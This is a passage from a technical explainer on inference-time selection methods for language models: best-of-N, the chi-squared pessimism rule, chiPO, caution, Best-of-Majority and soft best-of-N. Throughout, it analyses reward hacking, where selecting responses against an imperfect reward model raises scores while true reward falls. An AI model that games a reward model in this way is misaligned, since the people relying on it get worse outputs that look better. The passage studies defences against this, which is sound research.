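The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. It holds if true reward rises and then falls, only once, as the score increases, but it can fail otherwise. For example, suppose responses are worth 0 in the bottom 90% of scores, 1 from there to the top 0.1%, 0 from there to the top one in a million, and 1 above that. The expected true reward is 0.10 with one sample, 0.93 with 30, 0.01 with 10,000 and 0.63 with a million, so it rises, falls and then rises again.

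Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that finding the $N$ at which true reward peaks requires true-reward labels for a sample of responses. The sample has to include responses with very high scores, since those are the ones best-of-N selects when $N$ is large. Labels from other prompts give a compromise value of $N$, which can be far too high for some prompts and too low for others.

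## How does a chi-squared penalty prevent the decline?

In best-of-N, $N$ sets both how widely the rule searches and how far it moves from the base model. The chi-squared rule, which Huang and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism, controls these separately. $N$ sets only the amount of computation, and a second parameter, $\beta$, sets how strongly the rule penalizes moving away from the base model. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, which has the same problem.

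### Pessimism about thin data

Suppose a record of past decisions contains 10,000 outcomes of action A, with an average reward of 0.7, and four outcomes of action B, with an average of 0.9. A program that picks the highest average picks B, although B's lead could easily be due to chance. If the record contains many rarely tried actions, the highest average will usually belong to one whose few outcomes happened to be good.

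Pessimism means subtracting a penalty from each action's estimate, larger where there are fewer data, and picking the action with the highest result. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the record shows that action in that situation. If the penalty is exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, A drops to 0.69 and B to 0.4, so the program picks A. B may be better, but the record isn't enough to confirm it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also justifies pessimism as a way to keep unreliable estimates of rarely tried actions from misleading the program, and presents a pessimistic method that needs close to the smallest possible number of samples. Huang and colleagues cite two papers for pessimism's guarantees: Jin, Yang and Wang's *Is Pessimism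 Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*.

Counting doesn't work for long responses from a language model, because almost every one is unique. The chi-squared rule therefore applies pessimism to whole distributions. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the expected score of a response drawn from a distribution $\pi$, and $C_\pi$ for the coverage coefficient of $\pi$. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the expected score exceeds the expected true reward by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C_\pi}$. The geometric mean of two positive numbers is never above their average, so for any positive $\beta$,

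$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C_\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,C_\pi + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

This gives a lower bound on true reward:

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C_\pi - \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last term is the same for every distribution. In the convention of Huang and colleagues, the chi-squared divergence is $(C_\pi - 1)/2$, so the distribution with the highest lower bound is the one that maximises

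$$\hat J(\pi) - \beta\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the objective of the chi-squared rule.

### The penalty in training

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* first used this penalty to train language models, by modifying Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If a model maximises reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the starting model, the reward of each response equals $\beta \log w$ plus a constant, where $w$ is the response's density ratio to the starting model. DPO can therefore skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model until differences in $\beta \log w$ predict people's preferences.

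The modified method, χPO, replaces $\log w$ with $w + \log w$, where the added $w$ comes from a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce the probability of a low-reward response to exactly zero, and that response's reward can then no longer be recovered from the model's probabilities. Any positive weight on the logarithm gives the same guarantee.

With $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the regret of χPO is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the comparator's coefficient, up to factors that depend on the size of the model class and the range of rewards. The guarantee for DPO has the largest coefficient of any candidate model in place of $C$.

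The experiments were small, using a 1-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries, with GPT-4o judging the results against a baseline. With $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With $\beta = 0.005$ and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. χPO was much more robust, but overtraining still lowered its win rate by more than eight points at the larger $\beta$.

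### How the rule weights responses

When selecting among samples, no training is needed, because the best distribution has a simple formula. In terms of the density ratio $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the objective is, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[w(y)\,\hat r(y) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,w(y)^2\right].$$

The ratios can't be negative, and their average under the base model must be 1. To enforce the average, we subtract $\lambda w(y)$ inside the brackets, where $\lambda$ is a number to be found later (a Lagrange multiplier). Each response then has its own small maximisation problem. The derivative with respect to $w$ is $\hat r - \beta w - \lambda$, which is zero at $w = (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta$. If that value is negative, the best allowed choice is zero. Hence

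$$w(y) = \text{relu}\left(\frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right), \qquad \text{relu}(z) = \max\{z, 0\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the average of $w$ is 1. The rule discards every response that scores $\lambda$ or less and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it.

Suppose the base model has four equally likely responses, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. For the four ratios to average 1, the amounts by which the scores exceed $\lambda$ must add up to $4\beta$, which is 0.8 when $\beta = 0.2$. This happens at $\lambda = 0.4$, where the top two scores exceed $\lambda$ by 0.2 and 0.6. The table gives the probability of each response at three values of $\beta$, along with the expected score and the coverage coefficient of the output.

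| $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 1.0 | Expected score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 1.35 |

At $\beta = 0.05$, the rule always picks the top response. As $\beta$ grows, the output approaches the base model, whose expected score is 0.55.

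The offset $\lambda$ is easy to overlook. Hsu and colleagues describe the rule as a linear reweighting, in contrast to the exponential reweighting of a KL penalty, but their formula omits $\lambda$ and makes the weight proportional to the score itself. The strength of the penalty then cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1, so the formula matches the chi-squared rule only at the one setting where $\lambda$ is zero. In the example, that setting is $\beta = 0.55$, which is more cautious than any row of the table.

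Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the chi-squared rule also uses their sizes. In an earlier example, all scores were between 0.80 and 0.81, and best-of-N with 1,000 draws had a coefficient of about 500. If those scores are spread evenly over the range and $\beta$ is 0.001, the chi-squared rule's target distribution has a coefficient of about 3. The rule moves far from the base model only when doing so raises the expected score enough.

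The formula contains no likelihoods, so the rule does not identify unusual responses and mark them down. Two responses with the same score have the same density ratio, however common or rare they are. The protection comes from a limit on every ratio. Since $\text{relu}(z) \ge z$, the average of $(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta$ is at most 1, which means that $\lambda$ is at least the average score minus $\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1, it follows that

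$$w(y) \;\le\; 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.001$, no response can become more than 1,001 times as likely as it was under the base model. Responses that the base model produces once in 10,000 draws can therefore make up at most about 10% of the output, however high their scores are.

### From formula to algorithm

The exact $\lambda$ depends on the scores of all possible responses, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample. It then uses rejection sampling to draw from the weighted distribution:

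1. Draw $N$ responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the $\hat\lambda$ at which the average of $\text{relu}((\hat r(y_i) - \hat\lambda)/\beta)$ over the sample is 1.
3. Draw up to $N$ new responses. Accept each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M = (R_{\max} - \hat\lambda)/\beta$, and return the first one accepted.
4. If step 3 accepts nothing, return one more draw from the base model.

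For step 2, the algorithm sorts the scores and starts by assuming that every response has a positive weight. In the four-score example with $\beta = 0.2$, this gives $\hat\lambda = 0.55 - 0.2 = 0.35$. The lowest score is below 0.35, so that response can't have a positive weight, and the algorithm drops it and solves again. It repeats this until no remaining score is below $\hat\lambda$, which here gives $\hat\lambda = 0.4$. Apart from sorting, this takes one pass through the list.

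In step 3, $\beta$ cancels from the acceptance probability, which becomes $(\hat r(y) - \hat\lambda)/(R_{\max} - \hat\lambda)$. In the example, the algorithm accepts a response with score 0.6 one time in three and a response with score 1.0 every time. On average it accepts one draw in $M$. Since $M = 3$ here, it rejects ten draws in a row about 1.7% of the time.

### The guarantee

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared rule satisfies

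$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2} + \beta\, C + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{\beta}$$

whenever $N$ is at least of order $1/\beta$, ignoring a logarithm.

Most of the proof is already in the lower bound on true reward. Suppose for now that the rule samples exactly from its target distribution. This distribution maximises the lower bound, so its true reward is at least the value of the bound for the comparator:

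$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C - \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

The reward model may underrate the comparator, but by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$ on average. Replacing $\hat J(\pi^*)$ with $J(\pi^*)$ therefore adds one more term, and the regret is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,C + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

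The rest of the proof shows that estimating $\lambda$ and sometimes rejecting every draw don't change the order of the bound.

The term $\beta C$ appears because the penalty may keep the rule from following a comparator that really is better. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/\beta$ is the remaining risk of reward hacking, which grows as the penalty weakens. The coefficient of the rule's own output does not appear because a greedier output can be more overrated but also receives a larger penalty, and the two effects cancel. Best-of-N has no such penalty, so its bound keeps the term $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N}$.

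With $C = 100$ and an error of 0.01, and with constants and logarithms dropped, the terms are:

| $\beta$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$ | $\beta C$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/\beta$ | Sum | Draws, $1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 1,000 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 500 |
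| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 100 |

The three terms balance at $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt{C}$, or 0.001, where each is of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$. No selection rule can improve on that order in the worst case. The number of draws is of order $\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, or 1,000. With exact sampling, the bound at this $\beta$ is $2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C} = 0.2$, the same as for the earlier rule that capped the coefficient at $C$.

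These figures are orders of magnitude. With the constants in Huang and colleagues' proof, the guaranteed regret is about 0.3 and each of the two batches needs roughly 750,000 draws. Huang and colleagues don't try to keep those constants small, so the number of draws needed in practice could be far lower.

The best $\beta$ depends on the reward-model error and the coverage coefficient, and a user usually knows neither. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* discusses the same difficulty in training. Setting $\beta$ without reference to $C$ gives a bound proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$. In the selection problem, setting $\beta$ this way means choosing $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. If the error is 0.01 and $C$ is 10, the terms sum to 0.14, which is still useful. At $C = 100$, the same choice gives no guarantee, as the last row of the table shows.

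An overly strong penalty wastes good candidates even when the scores are perfect. Suppose 1% of responses are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. For any $\beta$ up to 0.01, the target distribution contains only correct responses. At $\beta = 0.02$, about half of its probability is on incorrect responses.

### Why not a KL penalty?

KL penalties are far more common in training, and Huang and colleagues note that others had already used rejection sampling to imitate their effect. The best distribution under a KL penalty has

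$$w(y) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

As a response's density ratio $w$ rises, the chi-squared penalty increases at a rate of $\beta w$, while the KL penalty increases at a rate of $\beta \log w$ plus a constant. Going from a ratio of 100 to 10,000 multiplies $w$ by 100 but only doubles $\log w$. A KL penalty therefore does little to stop a selection rule from concentrating on a few extremely rare responses with high scores.

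This also makes the KL target slow to sample from. Rejection sampling needs about as many draws as the largest density ratio. For rewards between 0 and 1, that ratio can approach $e^{1/\beta}$ with the KL penalty but is at most $1 + 1/\beta$ with the chi-squared penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, sampling takes up to about 22,000 draws with the KL penalty and 11 with chi-squared. At $\beta = 0.05$, it takes up to about 485 million and 21. The worst case occurs when almost all responses score near 0 and the high-scoring ones are rarer than one in $e^{1/\beta}$.

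The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same degree of caution under both penalties, so one might hope to fix the KL penalty by raising $\beta$. An example from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* tests this. The base model gives a safe response half the time, and that response is worth 0.5 and scores 0.5. Two other responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. One is worth 1 but scores 0, and the other is worth 0 but scores 1. Everything else is worth 0 and scores 0. The comparator always gives the safe response, so its coverage coefficient is only 2. Sampling exactly from each target distribution gives the following regret:

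| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.042 |

The KL rule almost always returns the worthless response with the top score when $\beta$ is small, and returns too many of the ordinary worthless ones when $\beta$ is large. Its lowest regret is 0.03, at $\beta$ near 0.145, while the chi-squared rule has a regret below 0.03 across most of the range. A KL penalty therefore works tolerably well here if one can find the right $\beta$, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also constructs a more elaborate case in which no $\beta$ works for the KL penalty.

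### What scaling-monotonic promises

Huang and colleagues call the chi-squared rule scaling-monotonic because, for any fixed $\beta$, its bound on regret holds at every sufficiently large $N$. The bound on best-of-N eventually becomes useless as $N$ grows, but the chi-squared bound stays the same. According to Sriraman and Block, the chi-squared rule was the only one with a proof of this kind before their own rule, although they also show that it can have a lower win rate than theirs.

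Measured performance can still fall as $N$ grows, because the promise covers only the guaranteed level. Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that the rule may do better than its bound at some $N$ and then get worse, but it won't drop below the bound.

The earlier example of rare, worthless responses with full scores shows such a decline. The base model produces these worthless responses once in 10,000 draws. Here, every other response is worth 0.9 and scores 0.9, and $\beta = 0.001$. The table gives the chance that each rule returns a worthless response.

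| $N$ | Best-of-N | Chi-squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 1% |

The expected true reward of the chi-squared rule falls from 0.900 with a single draw from the base model to 0.891, then stays there. Under best-of-N, the expected true reward falls to 0.33 at $N = 10{,}000$ and approaches zero as $N$ grows.

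The same limit applies if the reward model is right and the rare responses really are worth 1. The chi-squared rule still returns them only 1% of the time, while best-of-N with 100,000 draws almost always returns one, so the chi-squared rule's average reward is about 0.1 lower.

The guarantee also does not cover small $N$. With 10 draws in this example, the algorithm rejects all of them about 90% of the time and returns an ordinary draw from the base model instead, so it gains almost nothing from the reward model.

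### Experiments

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on school arithmetic (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They used several base models and four reward models, with about 1.4, 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they stored about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew random subsets, so they could try many settings without generating new text.

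Huang and colleagues' implementation differed from the algorithm in two ways. It used the same responses to estimate $\lambda$ and to run the rejection sampling, and when it rejected every response, it returned the best-of-N response instead of a fresh draw. The second change is sensible because rejecting every response is most likely when $N$ is small, and best-of-N is still fairly safe there. However, the plotted curves at small $N$ therefore partly show the performance of best-of-N. Huang and colleagues attribute a small dip in accuracy at low values of $\beta$ to this fallback.

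The table shows the relative change in accuracy from the base model, in percent, on GSM8K with $N = 8{,}192$. For example, an increase of 10% would take an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.55.

| Base model and rule | 1.4B reward model | 2B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, chi-squared | +0.87 | +5.61 | +12.03 | +12.44 |
| Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | −5.61 | +4.10 | +12.12 | +13.12 |
| Mistral-7B, chi-squared | +4.15 | +25.41 | +57.30 | +53.19 |
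| Mistral-7B, best-of-N | −12.10 | +22.46 | +58.31 | +63.69 |

The reported uncertainties are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 points for Mistral-7B. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N does worse than a single draw from either base model, and the chi-squared rule avoids this loss. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N is ahead, by a wide margin for Mistral-7B.

The other tasks show a similar pattern. With the weakest reward model, the chi-squared rule has the higher average in 10 of the 11 combinations of task and base model, and ties in the other. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N has the higher average in 7. Many of these differences are within the noise, especially on MMLU, where the uncertainties are often 5 points or more. A small trial on open-ended instructions, with 128 prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to show which rule was better.

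The comparison also favors the chi-squared rule. Huang and colleagues report that rule at its best $\beta$, but they report best-of-N at a fixed and very large $N$, where reward hacking is most likely. They say that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ performs about as well. The experiments therefore support the claim that the chi-squared rule makes a large $N$ safer, but not that it beats best-of-N with a similarly well-tuned $N$.

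The chi-squared rule's losses to best-of-N are more surprising because $\beta$ was tuned. The rule turns into best-of-N as $\beta$ approaches zero, so tuning over a wide enough range should let it at least match best-of-N. The gap of more than 10 points for Mistral-7B suggests that the values tried did not go low enough. In the plots for Mistral-7B, the chi-squared rule showed less reward hacking than best-of-N across a range of $\beta$ values, but avoiding reward hacking entirely usually took some tuning. Tuning $\beta$ requires correctness labels, as tuning $N$ does.

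The tasks in the main experiments favour best-of-N because every answer is either right or wrong, and on such tasks a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal in theory. Huang and colleagues think this is probably why the two rules perform so similarly. The chi-squared rule's main theoretical advantage is its lower regret when the uniform coefficient is much larger than the average one, and this remains untested.

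In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call the chi-squared rule, which Block helped develop, "overly conservative in practice" because it restrains all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. The results with strong reward models fit this criticism. Huang and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a further penalty may be more cautious than necessary when a reward model already underrates good responses.

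## Which other selection rules resist reward hacking?

Yu and colleagues propose an alternative to the chi-squared rule, called caution, that is meant to discount only the scores that are likely to be wrong and select greedily on the rest.

### Caution

Caution measures how unfamiliar a response is by training a second network to imitate part of the reward model:

1. Freeze the reward model and take its internal activations after the first ten layers, $T(y)$, as a target.
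2. Sample responses from the base model on a set of training prompts, and train the second network, $P$, to predict the activations for them.
3. For a new prompt, draw $N$ responses and give each the penalised score $\hat r(y) - \lambda \lVert P(y) - T(y) \rVert^2$.
4. Return the response with the highest penalised score.

A network usually predicts well on examples like those it was trained on and badly on others, so a large error marks a response as atypical. Training the network requires prompts but no correctness labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the response. The method reverses a technique called curiosity, which gives a learning program extra reward for reaching situations where its predictions fail.

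Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 responses per prompt. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, but also applied it to MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table gives the highest accuracy across all values of $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$, in percent.

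| Test set | Best-of-N | Caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removes most of the decline in accuracy. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with caution as rising throughout, but by their figures it ends 1.5 points below its peak. On the other two datasets, picking the most familiar response without the reward model works better than combining familiarity with the reward model.

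The weight $\lambda$ therefore has to be larger when the reward model is less reliable, and measuring that reliability requires correctness labels. A comparison on GSM8K varied $\lambda$ from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). With $N = 512$, accuracy was 72.5% at $\lambda = 0.2$, 80.2% at $\lambda = 0.6$ and 81.0% at $\lambda = 0.8$. The paper's list of settings gives $\lambda = 0.2$, but its main result is consistent with a weight near 0.8.

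The choice of prediction target also matters. When the second network predicted the activations of a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy at $N = 512$ never exceeded 74.9%. A more elaborate predictor halved the prediction error but lowered final accuracy from about 82% to between 78% and 80%. Yu and colleagues think this predictor had become too good at predicting activations even for unusual responses.

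In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. The solution also lacked the answer line that the prompt required. Some of caution's advantage may therefore come from ranking responses in the expected format higher, which would help less on tasks without an expected format.

The theorem that supports caution applies to a much simpler setting. Each response is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward is a linear function that depends on only a few directions. The reward model is also linear and is exactly right in those directions, so all its errors come from the irrelevant ones. The second network is trained only on examples in the relevant directions, so its error measures how far a response extends into the irrelevant ones.

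Suppose the irrelevant part of the score varies as much as the true reward does. Best-of-N then achieves $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the true reward of the best response in its batch, at every $N$. Caution falls short of the best response by at most a fixed amount, regardless of $N$. Since the best response's reward grows as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, the percentage of it that caution achieves approaches 100%. With a single irrelevant direction, the bound on caution's shortfall is about 0.8 standard deviations of the true reward, which guarantees an advantage over best-of-N only beyond roughly 200 draws.

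Best-of-N never declines in this setting, because 71% of a growing quantity also grows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the rise and fall seen in the experiments, though it does show that caution can gain more from extra draws. The training data also differ, because the second network in the experiments learned from the base model's own responses. In the theorem's setting, such responses would generally include the irrelevant directions, so a fully trained linear predictor would learn those directions too and the penalty would vanish. Yu and colleagues say they don't intend the setting as a realistic model of language.

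### Best-of-Majority

A simpler sign that an answer is typical is that the base model keeps producing it. *Best-of-Majority* presents a rule that uses this sign before it consults the reward model:

1. Draw $N$ responses and compute the share of the batch that each distinct answer makes up.
2. Discard every answer whose share is below a threshold $\alpha$.
3. Return the $k$ highest-scoring answers that remain, or all of them if there are fewer than $k$.

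With $k = 1$, the rule returns one answer, as best-of-N does. With larger $k$, it returns $k$ answers and only the best one counts, as when a user can try several solutions.

The theory assumes a single best answer, $y^*$, with a true reward of 1. The comparator always gives this answer, so $C = 1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)$, and the threshold is $\alpha = 3/(4C)$. If $C = 100$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the best answer appears about 100 times, above the threshold of 75. A worthless answer with probability 1/10,000 under the base model appears about once, so the rule discards it however high its score.

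The guarantee depends on the claim that, with high probability, the best answer survives and every surviving answer has a base probability of at least $1/(4C)$. The proof uses the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability that a count will differ greatly from its average.

The best answer appears $N/C$ times on average. The rule discards it only if its count is more than 25% below that, which has probability at most $e^{-N/(32C)}$.

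An answer is rare if its base probability is below $1/(4C)$. A rare answer survives only if it appears more than three times as often as expected. This is unlikely for any particular rare answer, but there may be billions of them, so the sum of their survival probabilities could exceed 1.

The proof therefore groups the rare answers into bins. Each answer goes into the first bin where the total base probability stays at or below $1/(2C)$, and a new bin opens only if none has room. When that happens, every existing bin must hold more than $1/(4C)$, because the answer that didn't fit has probability below $1/(4C)$. The total probability is 1, and the best answer takes up $1/C$ of it, so there are fewer than $4C$ bins.

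If a rare answer survives, its whole bin makes up at least $3/(4C)$ of the batch. The bin's expected share is at most $1/(2C)$, so its count is at least 50% too high, which has probability at most $e^{-N/(20C)}$. Adding this up over the bins gives

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \;\le\; e^{-N/(32C)} + 4C\,e^{-N/(20C)}.$$

For $C = 100$ and 22,000 draws, this is below 1%.

If an answer has a base probability of at least $1/(4C)$, the reward model's error on it is at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$, because its squared error times its base probability is only one part of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$. With $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$ and $C = 100$, this bound is 0.2.

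### Submitting several answers

If the best answer is among the $k$ submitted, the regret is zero. Otherwise, the rule has submitted $k$ answers that all score at least as high as $y^*$. Write $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ for the reward model's error on $y^*$ and $\Delta_i$ for its error on the $i$-th submitted answer. That answer's true reward is then at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \Delta_i$ below the best, and only the best submission counts. Since the smallest error is no larger than the root-mean-square of all $k$,

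$$\min_i \Delta_i \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{4C}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)\,\Delta_i^2} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{k}}.$$

The middle step uses the minimum base probability of $1/(4C)$. Including the small chance of failure, the regret is at most of order

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{k}}.$$

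No rule can improve on this order in the worst case when $C$ is at least $2k$. The proof extends the earlier two-set construction to $2k$ answers, each with base probability $1/C$ and a score of 1. One answer is worth 1 and the others $1 - b$. Setting $b = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C/(2k-1)}$ makes the reward-model error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. Any $k$ submissions miss the good answer for at least half of its possible positions, so some position gives a regret of at least $b/2$. With the shared numbers, this lower bound is 0.05 for one submission, as before, and 0.019 for four.

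A similar construction gives a lower bound for the term $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. All $2k$ answers score $1 - \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, which is the true reward of every answer except one, whose true reward is 1. The regret is at least $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}/2$ for any $k$, so submitting more answers doesn't remove this term. For a single submission, the term doesn't change the order of the bound, because the base probability of $y^*$ ensures that $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$.

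Ignoring constants and logarithms, Best-of-Majority needs $C$ draws, or 100 with the shared numbers, while the chi-squared rule needs 1,000. This is consistent with the earlier lower bound on draws, because the hard cases for that bound involve a comparator that gives a valuable response only some of the time. Here the comparator always gives the same answer, so $C_\infty = C$.

Both simpler rules fail in this setting. Best-of-N with $k$ submissions can have regret of order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/k}$, which grows with $N$ until it reaches a constant. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answers, can fail even with a perfect reward model. If the correct answer appears 1% of the time and a half-right one 2% of the time, more draws make the half-right answer more likely to win.

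### Answers that repeat

*Best-of-Majority* includes tests on competition mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The main test of scaling used a set labelled AIME24, from an American high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers. The dataset linked in the paper is named for the years 1983 to 2024, so the set may include much more than the 2024 problems. The test used between 100 and 2,000 responses and one, three or five submissions.

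With 200 or more responses, Best-of-Majority was more accurate than both best-of-N and majority voting. Its accuracy didn't fall noticeably as $N$ grew, while best-of-N tended to get worse. The paper reports these results only as curves, which show accuracies of very roughly 40% to 60% for one submission. On GSM8K and AIME24, Best-of-Majority beat best-of-N only when $k$ was small.

The tests counted final answers rather than whole responses, grouping responses whose answers were mathematically equivalent and using each group's average score. Grouping is essential because long responses almost never repeat word for word. If all 2,000 responses are different, each makes up 0.05% of the batch, and a threshold of 0.5% discards them all. The rule therefore suits problems with short answers, but not essays or written proofs, unless there is a reliable way to decide which responses count as the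 same.

Setting the threshold requires knowing how often the base model finds the best answer, which is usually unknown. For all but the smallest batches, the tests used $\alpha = 0.005$, the theorem's threshold for $C = 150$. If the base model finds the correct answer in only 0.3% of attempts, that threshold discards it, and drawing more responses makes discarding it more certain. A frequency threshold also doesn't remove wrong answers that the base model gives often.

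### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws $N$ responses, scores them, and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. The probability of picking response $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\hat r(y_j)/\beta}}.$$

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula by maximising the expected score plus $\beta$ times the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness. The rule approaches best-of-N as $\beta$ approaches zero, and a single draw from the base model as $\beta$ grows without limit.

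As the number of draws $N$ grows, the output distribution approaches the one that is best under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the two shrinks at a rate of $1/N$ and that this rate can't be improved in general.

The safety comes from a cap on density ratios. For scores between 0 and 1, a response has the best chance of selection if it scores 1 and all the others score 0. No response can therefore become more likely than under the base model by a factor greater than

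$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-1/\beta}} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

Aminian and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the left-hand side also bounds the KL divergence from the base model. At $N = 1{,}000$, the cap before taking the logarithm is 7.3 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 957 for $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 1,000 for best-of-N.

The exponential makes soft best-of-N sensitive to $\beta$. In the earlier example, one response in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, while the others score 0.9. With unlimited draws, soft best-of-N returns a worthless response 1.5% of the time at $\beta = 0.02$ and 69% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$.

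For their regret analysis, Aminian and colleagues replace the mean squared error with a "tilted" error that gives more weight to large mistakes as $\beta$ falls:

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r^*(y) - \hat r(y))^2/\beta}\right].$$

The tilted error approaches the mean squared error as $\beta$ grows very large, and the largest squared error on any response as $\beta$ approaches zero. If a reward model is wrong by 1 on one response in 10,000 and perfect elsewhere, its mean squared error is 0.0001, but its tilted error is 0.12 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.91 at $\beta = 0.01$. A greedier rule therefore needs a reward model that avoids even rare large mistakes.

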